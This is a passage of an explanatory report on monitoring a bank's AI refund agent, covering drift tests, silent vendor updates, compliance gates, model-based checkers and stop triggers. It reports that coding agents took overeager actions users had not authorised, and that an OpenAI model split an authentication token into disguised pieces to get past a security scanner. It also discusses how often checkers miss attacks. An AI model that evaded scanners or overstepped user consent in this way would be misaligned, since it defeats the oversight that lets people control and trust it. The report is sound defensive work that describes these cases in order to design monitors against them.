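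| The bank or vendor retrains the model | Replay before release; sequential test afterwards | Each new baseline absorbs a little drift |

Combining methods helps to locate the cause. If live refunds rise while replays stay the same, customers' requests or the agent's memory has probably changed. If replays with recorded tool responses match the baseline but replays through the live tools do not, the bank should check the tools. Replays through the live tools need dummy accounts so that no test pays out real money.

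### Changes behind a vendor's interface

A bank usually reaches a vendor's model through an API, an interface that takes requests from the bank's software and returns the model's output. Each request names the model to use. Some names are aliases, which the vendor can point at a newer version at any time, so the agent can change without any edit to the bank's code. Other names identify a fixed snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", an alias, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", a snapshot, and classes reliance on an alias as a coding fault.

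Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how far outsiders can follow such changes. They define a silent update as one that materially affects users without public disclosure. It may involve the model's weights, but it may also involve the vendor's hidden instructions, its safety filters, or the routing that decides which model handles a request. Across nine companies that sell access to their own models, they found:

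- All nine offer versioned model names.
- Five document a snapshot that customers can fix in place.
- Two publish a central list of the snapshot behind each alias.
- None gives outsiders enough information to match an API response to the safety evaluation of the exact model that produced it.

One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence. A large bank may get better information under a private contract. But providers do change the model behind an alias. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

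For the refund agent, the version log that Aldridge and Krawciw require would grow by 100,000 entries a day. If the vendor moved the alias at 14:00, the bank could compare refunds before and after that time instead of searching a month of data. Each entry should also record the versions of the bank's prompt and tools.

A version log misses any change the vendor doesn't label, such as a change to a safety filter that leaves the model's name the same. Using a fixed snapshot does not fully solve the problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that vendors may still change the software and hardware that run a model, or modify the model itself to resist new attacks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors at one vendor that affected up to 16% of requests.

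Researchers have measured several changes of this kind from outside. In the best-known case, Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

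*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4 by repeatedly giving it a prompt that asked it to score pseudo-scientific claims. In October 2025 its scores on the web interface ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times. xAI had documented no new version, though Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. This finding comes from a single prompt, but a monitor connected only to the API would have reported no change, which is why a bank should test an agent through the same route its customers use.

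None of these studies shows how common silent changes are. The researchers also did not state the smallest change their tests could detect, so a "no change" result from the same methods would be hard to interpret.

### Checking the model cheaply and often

Replaying hundreds of full disputes every hour would be expensive. Several research groups have developed cheaper tests that detect whether the model behind an API has changed at all:

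- *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to text collected at different times. It needs large samples of text, but it can also detect subtle prompt injection, in which someone slips hidden instructions into the model's input.
- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but only some vendors return these probabilities.
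- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts on which two next words are almost tied for first place. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so the output changes noticeably. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest that uses output alone, with accuracy close to that of methods that see probabilities.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that records a baseline sample of a model's responses, takes a new sample every few hours, and calculates how likely the difference would be if the model had not changed. The service combines evidence across rounds before it reports a change. Running a separate test every four hours instead, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would produce about 110 false alarms a year for a model that never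 changed.

These tests are best used to decide when to replay the full set of disputes, because they do not show whether a change matters. One step of fine-tuning, for example, might leave every refund decision unchanged. The bank should also replay the disputes on a fixed schedule, because testing the vendor's model will not detect changes in the bank's own prompt or tools. It should get the vendor's written permission for testing, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

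When the vendor announces an update, the bank can test the new version before switching to it. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes an automatic gate that runs the new version on the organisation's own tasks and blocks it if it misses set standards for safety and performance. A person must then review the update before the organisation adopts it. This works only if the old snapshot remains available in the meantime.

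### Drift within a session

An agent's behaviour can also change as its working memory fills, even if no component is updated. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted probe questions into long coding sessions to test whether the accumulated work changed a model's answers. It tested four Anthropic models at eight points over 1,500 steps, asking five questions in five phrasings each time, and counted a score above 0.30 as drift.

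| Model | When drift appeared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Step 1 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | By step 5 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By step 25 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not within 1,500 steps | Never beyond 0.24 |

These measurements cover how the models presented themselves, which can change without making their decisions worse. The main finding for a bank is that models from the same vendor can differ widely, so test results for one do not apply to another. If the refund agent starts each dispute with an empty memory, this kind of drift has little time to develop. If it keeps notes on customers or handles long conversations, the bank should include long histories in its replays.

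*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more dramatic figures from a simulation of 847 workflows. Drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. All of these results depend on the simulator's assumptions and are not evidence of how often deployed agents drift.

Rath's more useful contribution is a list of things to measure, including how often an agent chooses each tool, in what order it calls them, and what values it enters. He combines twelve such measures into an index in which 1 means perfect stability, and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. Averaging can hide a serious problem, because the values entered into tools, such as refund amounts, make up only a twelfth of the index. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 and the others stayed at 1, the index would still be about 0.92. A bank should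 set separate alarms for the few measures that involve money.

### Comparing the mix of actions

The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to compare two distributions. Lenders have long used it to check whether current loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. For each category, it takes the baseline share e and the current share a, and adds up:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

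By custom, a value below 0.1 means no important change. Suppose refunds double from 5% to 10% of the agent's tool calls:

| Type of call | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Account and rule lookups | 85% | 80% | 0.003 |
| Messages | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.038 |

The bank is paying out an extra $300,000 a day, yet the index is well under 0.1. With messages steady at 10%, refunds would have to reach about 14% of calls, nearly three times the baseline, to set off an alarm. The smaller drift from 5,000 to 5,500 refunds would give an index of about 0.0005.

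The usual threshold is too high for this purpose because it ignores the volume of data and what each action costs. If each call were independent, two samples of 100,000 calls from an unchanged agent would give an average PSI of about 0.00004, so a value of 0.038 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Real complaints cluster and vary by day of the week, so the bank should set the threshold using data from its own stable periods. It could also track refunds as a share of calls.

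The index also depends on the choice of categories. If the average refund rises from $60 to $150 and the mix of calls stays the same, a PSI based on types of call does not change, even though the agent is paying out an extra $450,000 a day. The bank could calculate a second index on refund amounts. If the amounts follow an exponential distribution, with many small refunds and a few large ones, that index would be close to 0.9. But the bank would still need a batch of refunds to calculate it reliably.

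### Testing after every refund

A sequential test updates its evidence with each new observation and stops as soon as it has enough. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is one of the simplest. The bank chooses a reference value halfway between the normal average refund, $60, and the average it wants to detect, $150. This gives $105. After each refund of x dollars, it updates a running score S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − 105)

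While refunds average $60, the score falls by $45 per refund on average, but the formula keeps it from going below zero. Once refunds average $150, the score rises by $45 per refund on average, so it takes about 20 refunds to reach an alarm threshold of $900. The agent pays a refund about every 17 seconds, so the alarm comes after about six minutes. By then the bank has lost about $1,800 more than usual.

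As with the regret monitor, a lower threshold gives a faster alarm but more false ones. The size of this effect depends on how much refunds vary. If they are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the averages are:

| Threshold | Refunds until alarm after the change | Minutes | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 14 | 4 | 2.4 days |
| $900 | 21 | 6 | 86 days |
| $1,200 | 27 | 8 | 8 years |

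Each extra $300 on the threshold adds about two minutes to the delay and makes false alarms about 35 times rarer. For a single agent, $1,200 looks like a good threshold. Results with real refunds will probably be worse than those in the table, because a billing error can cause many large refunds in a row, and a single legitimate refund of more than $1,005 would set off the $900 alarm by itself. The bank can reduce the second problem by capping the amount that any one refund adds to the score and reviewing very large refunds separately.

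The test is much slower to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed to find. If the average refund rose only from $60 to $70, the $900 test would take about 20,000 refunds, or four days, to detect the rise, and the bank would lose about $200,000. A second CUSUM with a reference value of $65 and a threshold of about $3,350 would detect it in roughly 600 refunds, or three hours, with the same rate of false alarms. Running both tests covers sudden jumps and slow increases but produces about twice as many false alarms.

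A CUSUM on live refunds raises the same alarm whether the agent has drifted or a merchant has overcharged thousands of customers. After an alarm, the bank should check the version log and replay its saved disputes through the agent. If neither check shows a change, the incoming disputes have probably changed.

### A vendor component that changes a whole pipeline

In some systems, the language model supplies only one input to a conventional calculation. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, describe a trading strategy like that of Aldridge and Krawciw's imaginary hedge fund. It works in four steps:

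1. The embedding model turns each news article about a company into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The researchers average these lists over all of a company's articles in a month.
3. They use regression to remove whatever they could have predicted from 132 known characteristics of the stock. They call the remainder "pure news".
4. A formula fitted to past data turns the pure news into a portfolio that buys some stocks and bets against others.

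They tested the strategy on 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 and measured its performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. They then repeated the test with other embedding models:

| Embedding model | Parameters | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2.1 |
| Mistral (main model) | 7 billion | 3.1 |
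| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 4.1 |

Changing this one component raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.5 to 4.1. Didisheim and colleagues ran openly available models on their own hardware and tested the strategy on historical data, so they did not observe a vendor update.

A silent update in live trading could do more damage than the table suggests, because in the historical tests the researchers fitted the portfolio formula separately to each model's numbers. A fund that didn't know about an update would apply its old formula to the new model's numbers. The 17th number from the new model may not represent the same thing as the 17th number from the old one, so even a better embedding model could produce a worse portfolio.

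Returns would reveal the problem slowly. The uncertainty in a measured annual Sharpe ratio is at least 1/√T after T years, so a fund would need four years or more of returns to be reasonably confident that a fall from 3.1 to 2.1 was not bad luck. The fund might also attribute the fall to changes in the market. The strategy's five-year Sharpe ratio did fall, from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 at the end of the sample, and Didisheim and colleagues think this was probably because other investors had begun to use language models too.

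The fund could check much faster by sending the vendor the same hundred articles every morning and comparing the numbers returned with saved copies. Embedding models do not choose words at random, so an unchanged model should return almost identical numbers. A larger difference would reveal the update within a day. The fund should then stop trading on the new numbers until it has run its historical articles through the new model and refitted the portfolio formula.

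## Compliance agents: checking actions against written rules

A compliance agent checks each action against the written policy, whereas drift monitors compare an agent with its own past behaviour. A compliance agent can therefore stop a forbidden refund even if the monitored agent has paid similar refunds since launch. Aldridge and Krawciw require compliance agents in their engineering layer but give no design for them there. Their 90-day implementation plan schedules policy-stability monitoring, kill switches and action ceilings, but no compliance agents. A bank therefore has to borrow a design from security engineers and AI developers.

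### What counts as a compliance agent

In the systems these groups have built, a checker compares a proposed action with the organisation's rules and returns a verdict, which the surrounding software enforces. "Agent" is a loose term, because the simplest version is a set of coded rules that makes no choices. The defining feature of a compliance agent is that it can block an action or escalate it to a person.

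Several other systems have similar names or do neighbouring jobs. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay $900, and the written policy requires a supervisor's approval for that amount:

| System | What happens to the $900 refund |
|---|---|
| Compliance agent | It holds the payment and sends the request to a supervisor |
| AI that does compliance paperwork | It may later draft a report that mentions the payment |
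| Passive logger | It records the payment, which goes through |
| Drift monitor | It adds the payment to its statistics and raises an alarm only if the overall pattern has changed |
| Human approver | A supervisor decides whether to pay, provided that something has held the payment |

A compliance agent decides most cases automatically and leaves people the few that need judgement. Without it, people would have to check all 100,000 tool calls the refund agent makes each day, which would take about 278 hours of work at ten seconds per call.

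### One refund at the execution gate

The execution gate is the point in the software that every action must pass through before it takes effect. For the refund agent, the bank would place it between the agent and the payment system. The gate, not the agent, holds the password or key that the payment system requires, so the agent can only request a refund. The bank also has to close other routes to the same result, such as a tool that credits an account directly.

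Suppose the written policy contains four rules. Total refunds on a charge may not exceed the charge. Any refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval. Frozen accounts receive no refunds, and staff must review a customer's fourth refund within 90 days. A customer disputes a $140 hotel charge, and the agent decides to refund all of it.

1. **Proposed action.** The agent submits a structured request that names the account, the charge, the amount and the reason.
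2. **Context lookup.** The gate consults the bank's own records. They show that the bank already refunded $40 of this charge last week, that the account is open, and that the customer has had no other refunds in 90 days.
3. **Rule evaluation.** The new refund would bring the total to $180 on a $140 charge, which breaks the first rule. The request satisfies the other three.
4. **Verdict.** The gate applies the strictest result, so it blocks the payment and tells the agent why. The agent can then request $100, which would pass. A $600 refund on a $600 charge would instead wait for a supervisor.
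5. **Record.** The gate saves the request, the facts it looked up, the version of the rules, the verdict and the payment system's response.

The lookup matters because the agent's account of the facts may be wrong, as it was when a new tool returned only the last thirty days of refunds. A gate that reads the payment records itself would still block a second refund of the same charge.

If the agent submits the same $140 refund twice within a second, both lookups may show that the bank has paid nothing yet, and both refunds may pass. The gate can prevent this by reserving the amount against the charge before it releases any money. When a supervisor approves a refund, the gate should release the exact request that the supervisor saw, because the amount or the account could change if the agent had to submit it again.

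The bank must also choose what the gate does when a lookup fails. A gate that fails closed holds every refund until the records are available again. At the agent's usual pace, a ten-minute outage would keep about 35 customers waiting, which is a small problem compared with paying refunds unchecked.

Most of the work is turning the written policy into code. For example, the limit in "refunds of up to $500 need no approval" could apply to each payment, each dispute or each customer. A programmer has to pick one, and the people responsible for the policy should confirm the choice. The coded rule then applies to every refund, no matter how the agent's decision policy changes. This solves the compliance-as-PDF problem for any rule the bank can write as code.

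### AAGATE: a gateway, a rule engine and a shadow monitor

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source governance platform for AI agents that runs on Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines. An agent that needs to do something outside the platform posts a request to a queue. A component called the Tool-Gateway checks the request against lists of permitted actions and limits on how often they can be taken, and carries it out if it passes. It then logs the request and the response with a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the entry.

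The network blocks outside traffic from every component except the Tool-Gateway, so every external action must pass through it. For each action, the platform also issues a short-lived credential that works only for that action. An agent that obtained one could not use it to make a different payment.

A second component, the ComplianceAgent, reads the events that pass through the gateway. It applies rules written in Rego, a language for policies that software can evaluate, and uses a language model to look for problems such as leaked personal data. An orchestrator scores the findings and chooses a response. In one example, a high-risk agent's misuse of a tool scores 8.7, and the orchestrator isolates the agent and revokes its credentials. A problem in the software supply chain scores 5.0, and the orchestrator tracks it, arranges a patch and notifies the owner.

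Huang and colleagues don't make clear when the ComplianceAgent acts. In one passage it checks outputs before the gateway passes them on, but in another it reads a stream of gateway events, some of which may describe actions already taken. A bank that copies the design should put its payment rules in the gateway itself, where they can stop a refund, and use the event stream to look for patterns across many actions.

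The platform uses a language model to translate regulations and internal rules into Rego. This saves programmers' time, but a mistranslation would affect every later decision. The division of duties accompanying the design has security staff translate and sign the rules and makes privacy staff accountable for them. The bank could also write a few dozen sample refunds with known correct verdicts, including one of exactly $500, and run them through each new version of the rules.

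For each high-risk agent, AAGATE also runs a "shadow monitor" in a separate container, on a different model. The monitor re-evaluates the agent's planned actions before they take effect. If it detects a deviation, it sends a critical alert and the orchestrator cuts off the agent's network access. The ComplianceAgent is less independent because it queries the same locally hosted model as the agent that plans the work. Huang and colleagues report no error rates for either component, so AAGATE is useful as a blueprint but provides no evidence of how many breaches such a system would catch.

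### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

AAGATE is a complete platform, whereas Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open specification in beta, covers only the connection between an agent and its rules. Microsoft found that its customers were scattering rules across prompts, application code and the settings of different agent frameworks, so compliance teams had no single place to write or audit them. Rules in a prompt are particularly weak because they appear in the same text as users' messages, and an agent can fail to follow them.

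The specification defines eight points at which software can check an agent. The refund agent could use them as follows:

| Point | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Start of the agent | Refuse to start on a model version that the bank has not approved |
| Customer's input | Flag a message that contains instructions aimed at the agent |
| Before a call to the model | Remove full card numbers from the text |
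| After a call to the model | Reject a response that names a tool the agent may not use |
| Before a tool call | Hold a refund above $500 |
| After a tool call | Remove another customer's data from the result |
| Final output | Block a promise that contradicts the bank's refund rules |
| End of the agent's session | Save the records for audit |

The payment rules should be checked before the tool call, but the output check is still needed to cover false statements. Air Canada's chatbot made such a statement without making a payment, so a check on payments would not have examined it.

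At each point, the software assembles a standard record for the rule engine. The record contains the item to check, a snapshot of the wider context, the tool's security labels, and any evidence from classifiers or other services. The engine returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate, and can also remove sensitive text. If the system cannot process the rules or the evidence, the specification requires it to fail closed, which means blocking the item.

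In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent may write only to people inside the company. One file labels the email tool "internal" and sets a Rego rule to run before a tool call. When the agent tries to write to an outside address, the rule denies the call. Python and Node programs load the same file and get the same result, so a company can change its agent framework without rewriting its rules.

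The engine keeps no record of earlier checks, so a limit on a customer's fourth refund works only if the bank's software includes the earlier refunds in the snapshot. If a Rego rule denies payment when the refund count exceeds three and the count is missing, the condition is undefined and the rule does not block the payment. The bank should therefore write rules that deny by default and allow a refund only when every required fact is present.

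The specification also relies on the host, the program that runs the agent, to carry out the verdict. If part of that program can reach the payment system without first getting a verdict, the rules don't apply there. A bank could combine the two designs, using Microsoft's format for the rules and an AAGATE-style gateway to make sure every payment meets them.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Some rules depend on what an agent has already done. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to post in Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but the same permission becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. Checking only the permission cannot distinguish these situations.

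The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such checks in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that observes a program's steps as they occur and can halt the program before a forbidden step. The monitor can base its decision only on past steps and the step about to happen, not on what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

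Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets two conditions. First, whether a run of the program breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other possible runs. Second, every violation must become definite at some finite point, after which nothing the program does can undo it. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule, then σ has a finite opening part α such that α followed by any continuation β also breaks the rule. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. The monitor enforces one by blocking the step that would complete α.

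He described these monitors as security automata, which have a set of states and a list of the steps permitted in each. The Slack rule needs two states. The agent starts in an open state, where it may read and post. Reading a confidential document moves it to a restricted state, where it may not post.

The same idea prevents an agent from splitting a large refund. Suppose a customer disputes a $1,200 charge and the agent tries to issue three refunds of $400. If the gate checks each refund separately, all three fall below the $500 limit. If it keeps a running total for each dispute, the second refund brings the total to $800, and the gate sends that refund to a supervisor.

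| Rule | Can the gate enforce it? | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $500 without approval | Yes | The proposed refund |
| No more than $500 in total per dispute without approval | Yes | A running total |
| No outside message after reading a confidential file | Yes | A record of files read |
| Every dispute eventually receives an answer | No | Knowledge of the future |
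| A decision never depends on the customer's ethnicity | No | Knowledge of what the agent would have done for someone else |

The rule about answering disputes fails Schneider's test because an answer could always come later. Adding a deadline makes the breach definite, but a gate that blocks actions still can't prevent it, because the breach is a failure to act. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that Regulation E, the US rule on errors in electronic transfers, typically requires a preliminary decision within ten business days. A bank could have its software alert staff on the eighth day.

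The ethnicity rule compares the agent's decision with the one it would have made if the customer's ethnicity were different. The bank can test this outside the gate by replaying saved disputes with the customer's name or postcode changed and comparing the decisions.

Real gates can do slightly more than Schneider's monitor because they can also delay or add actions. If every refund needs an entry in the bank's ledger, the gate can write the entry before it releases the money. But even when a rule is enforceable in theory, the gate must be able to identify the facts the rule depends on. If the agent opens a new dispute number for each $400 refund, the running total restarts from zero each time, although a person who read the three complaints would see that they concern the same purchase.

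### Checkers built on a language model

A language model can also read the complaints and apply rules that nobody can reduce to code, such as one that lets the bank refund a fee when a customer has suffered "significant inconvenience". But the bank has to accept that the checker will sometimes be wrong.

The most detailed public accounts are of coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that replaces the programmer's approval of individual commands. Actions that only read files pass automatically, as do edits inside the current project, which the programmer can easily undo. A model reviews everything else in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, it re-examines the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding.

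The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the checker to accept a bad action, and its tool results, which may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, the checker was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it also saw the removed material. It caught the most when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

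Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real commands from its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

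The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A refund checker could make the same mistake when a customer writes "please sort this out" without asking for money.

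When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. A bank could use the same rule to catch an agent that keeps submitting variations of a refund request until one passes.

### Published error rates

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the checker with human approvers. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and at one point replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the checker blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

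The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the checker allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a bank employee with real money at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the decline in the testers' attention is a concern for any bank that plans to rely on staff approving actions all day.

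Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the checker. The checker missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. This improvement suggests that a bank should give a model-based checker the same account records that its coded rules use.

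OpenAI has a similar system called Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, and a separate Codex agent reviews its requests to act outside it. OpenAI has the reviewer consider the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. According to OpenAI's summary, the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, and sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than before. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI found the reviewer detected 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns that the reviewer offers no firm guarantee and sees only requests to cross a boundary.

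BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, reports a much less favourable result from a stress test of 253 actions. The testers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The system missed 81% of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The reported figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses were of types the model never checks, such as edits inside the project, so a better model would not have caught them.

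| Test | Breaches missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's Auto-review, according to Claw Times | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous cases, according to BestHub | 81% | 19.8% |

The range is wide mainly because the tests differ in difficulty. None of them involves refunds, so a bank would have to test its checker on its own disputes, including many borderline cases.

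### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Long-running agents are harder to review because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes its staff's use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a code that grants access to a system. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the complete token.

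OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of earlier incidents, the monitor caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than the previous safeguards, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low severity. OpenAI gave no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot compare the monitor with reviewers that examine one action at a time.

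The token case also shows a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its checker. OpenAI's model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. A reviewer that read those comments would have had strong evidence of a breach, while one that saw only the commands would have had to infer their purpose. But a reviewer that reads everything can also be misled by a persuasive excuse. Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary. A bank could run both, with the gate judging each refund from the request and the records, and a slower monitor reading complete sessions.

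### Ten breaches in 100,000 actions

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 100,000 daily tool calls break a rule, and a model-based checker detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless calls. Each day it would correctly flag about 9 breaches and wrongly flag about 500 harmless calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
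|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 500 | 99,490 | 99,990 |
| Total | 509 | 99,491 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 flags, or 1.8%, are real breaches. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the bank needs more than five full-time staff to find nine breaches a day. Because almost all the flags are false alarms, reviewers would approve almost every action and may start to do so by habit, as Anthropic's testers did.

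If b is the share of actions that are breaches, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is:

db / (db + f(1 − b))

f would have to fall to about 0.009%, less than a fiftieth of its assumed value, for half the flags to be real. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only one real flag a day and would not reduce the 500 false ones.

Checking fewer actions helps much more. Suppose all ten breaches are among the 5,000 refunds. If the model reviews only refunds, it raises about 25 false alarms a day and nine correct flags, so more than a quarter of its flags are real. The bank can cover the remaining calls, mostly lookups, with coded rules, such as one that lets the agent open only the account of the customer it is serving.

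Anthropic's two-stage design reduces false alarms in another way. At its published rates, the quick answer would flag about 8,500 harmless actions out of 100,000, and the second stage would reduce those false alarms to about 400. The full system would catch about eight of the ten breaches, compared with nine for the quick answer alone.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the gate does next. A coding agent can usually find another way to finish its work, so a mistaken block adds only one retry, but a customer with a valid claim has no alternative to the refund. The bank should therefore send most of the model's flags to staff and reserve automatic refusal for clear breaches of coded rules.

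Too many flags can also lead people to abandon the control. OpenAI warns that users bypass noisy defences, and says it accepted somewhat lower detection in its automated code reviewer to keep developers' trust. Even if a bank makes its gate impossible to bypass, tired staff may still not read 509 flags carefully.

### Who checks the checker?

A model-based checker can make mistakes, and so can a second model that supervises it, so adding checkers does not by itself make the system trustworthy. The usual safeguards are to enforce hard limits with fixed rules, run the checker on a different model from the agent's, and have people review a sample of the checker's decisions.

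Fixed rules are the most reliable way to stop an action because people can read them and test them exhaustively at the boundaries. The bank should run them separately from the model and apply whichever verdict is stricter. The model can then hold a refund that the rules allow, but it can't override the rules. If someone tricks the model into approving a $5,000 refund, the $500 rule still sends it to a supervisor.

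Anthropic's system follows this principle only in part. Most of a user's permission rules take effect before the model reviews anything. But the "hard denies" in the newer version, which cover actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation, depend on the model to recognise a forbidden action. A bank can avoid that dependence for amounts, accounts and totals by writing the rules in code.

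AAGATE's shadow monitor uses a different model from the main agent's. OpenAI uses another Codex agent but gives it a different job, because the main agent's training rewards finishing the user's task. Either approach may catch errors that the main agent would repeat if it reviewed its own work, although models can still share blind spots.

Human review of a random sample finds few missed breaches when such breaches are rare. In the example above, one breach a day passes unnoticed among 99,491 unflagged actions. Staff who checked 200 of those actions every day would find a missed breach about once every 500 days. If the missed breaches were all refunds and staff drew all 200 from refunds, they would find one about every 25 days.

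The bank can learn more by planting its own breaches. Each month, staff could submit 100 forbidden refunds on dummy accounts, mixed with ordinary requests, and count how many the checker stops. If it stops 90, its true detection rate for breaches of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. Some planted cases should resemble past mistakes, as in OpenAI's replays of its own incidents. The bank should also repeat the test whenever the checker's model, prompt or rules change, because a vendor can update the checker's model without telling the bank, just as it can with the refund agent's model.

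## What should trigger a stop: confidence signals, alarms and action ceilings

Even a well-tested compliance agent lets some breaches through, so the bank has to decide in advance when it will stop the refund agent. A trigger is the condition for a stop, and a mechanism carries out the stop, for example by revoking the agent's access or ending its process. Designing the two separately helps because several triggers can share one mechanism, and engineers can retune an oversensitive trigger without changing the mechanism. Each trigger also needs a scope, which may be one refund, all refunds or everything the agent does.

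### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signal inside the model | The model is almost evenly split between paying and declining | Misses confident mistakes |
| Drift alarm | The agent pays 38% of saved vague complaints instead of 30% | Needs many decisions, and raises false alarms |
| Rule breach | A refund would exceed the original charge | Misses mistakes that the rules permit |
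| Exceeded ceiling | Refunds in the past hour would pass a fixed total | Ignores losses below the ceiling |
| Human order | A supervisor reads a run of strange complaints | Depends on someone noticing |

A low-confidence signal, a rule breach or an exceeded ceiling can stop a payment before the money leaves the bank. A drift alarm usually comes later, because it depends on a pattern across many decisions. A person can act on information that no software receives, such as a call from another bank that uses the same model. Authorised staff should therefore be able to stop the agent on suspicion alone.

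Aldridge and Krawciw base their kill-switch trigger on confidence signals from inside the model. They treat the action ceiling as a separate control because it needs no information about the agent's state. But in practice the ceiling is also a trigger, because an agent that exceeds its total limit goes through the same escalation path as the kill switch.

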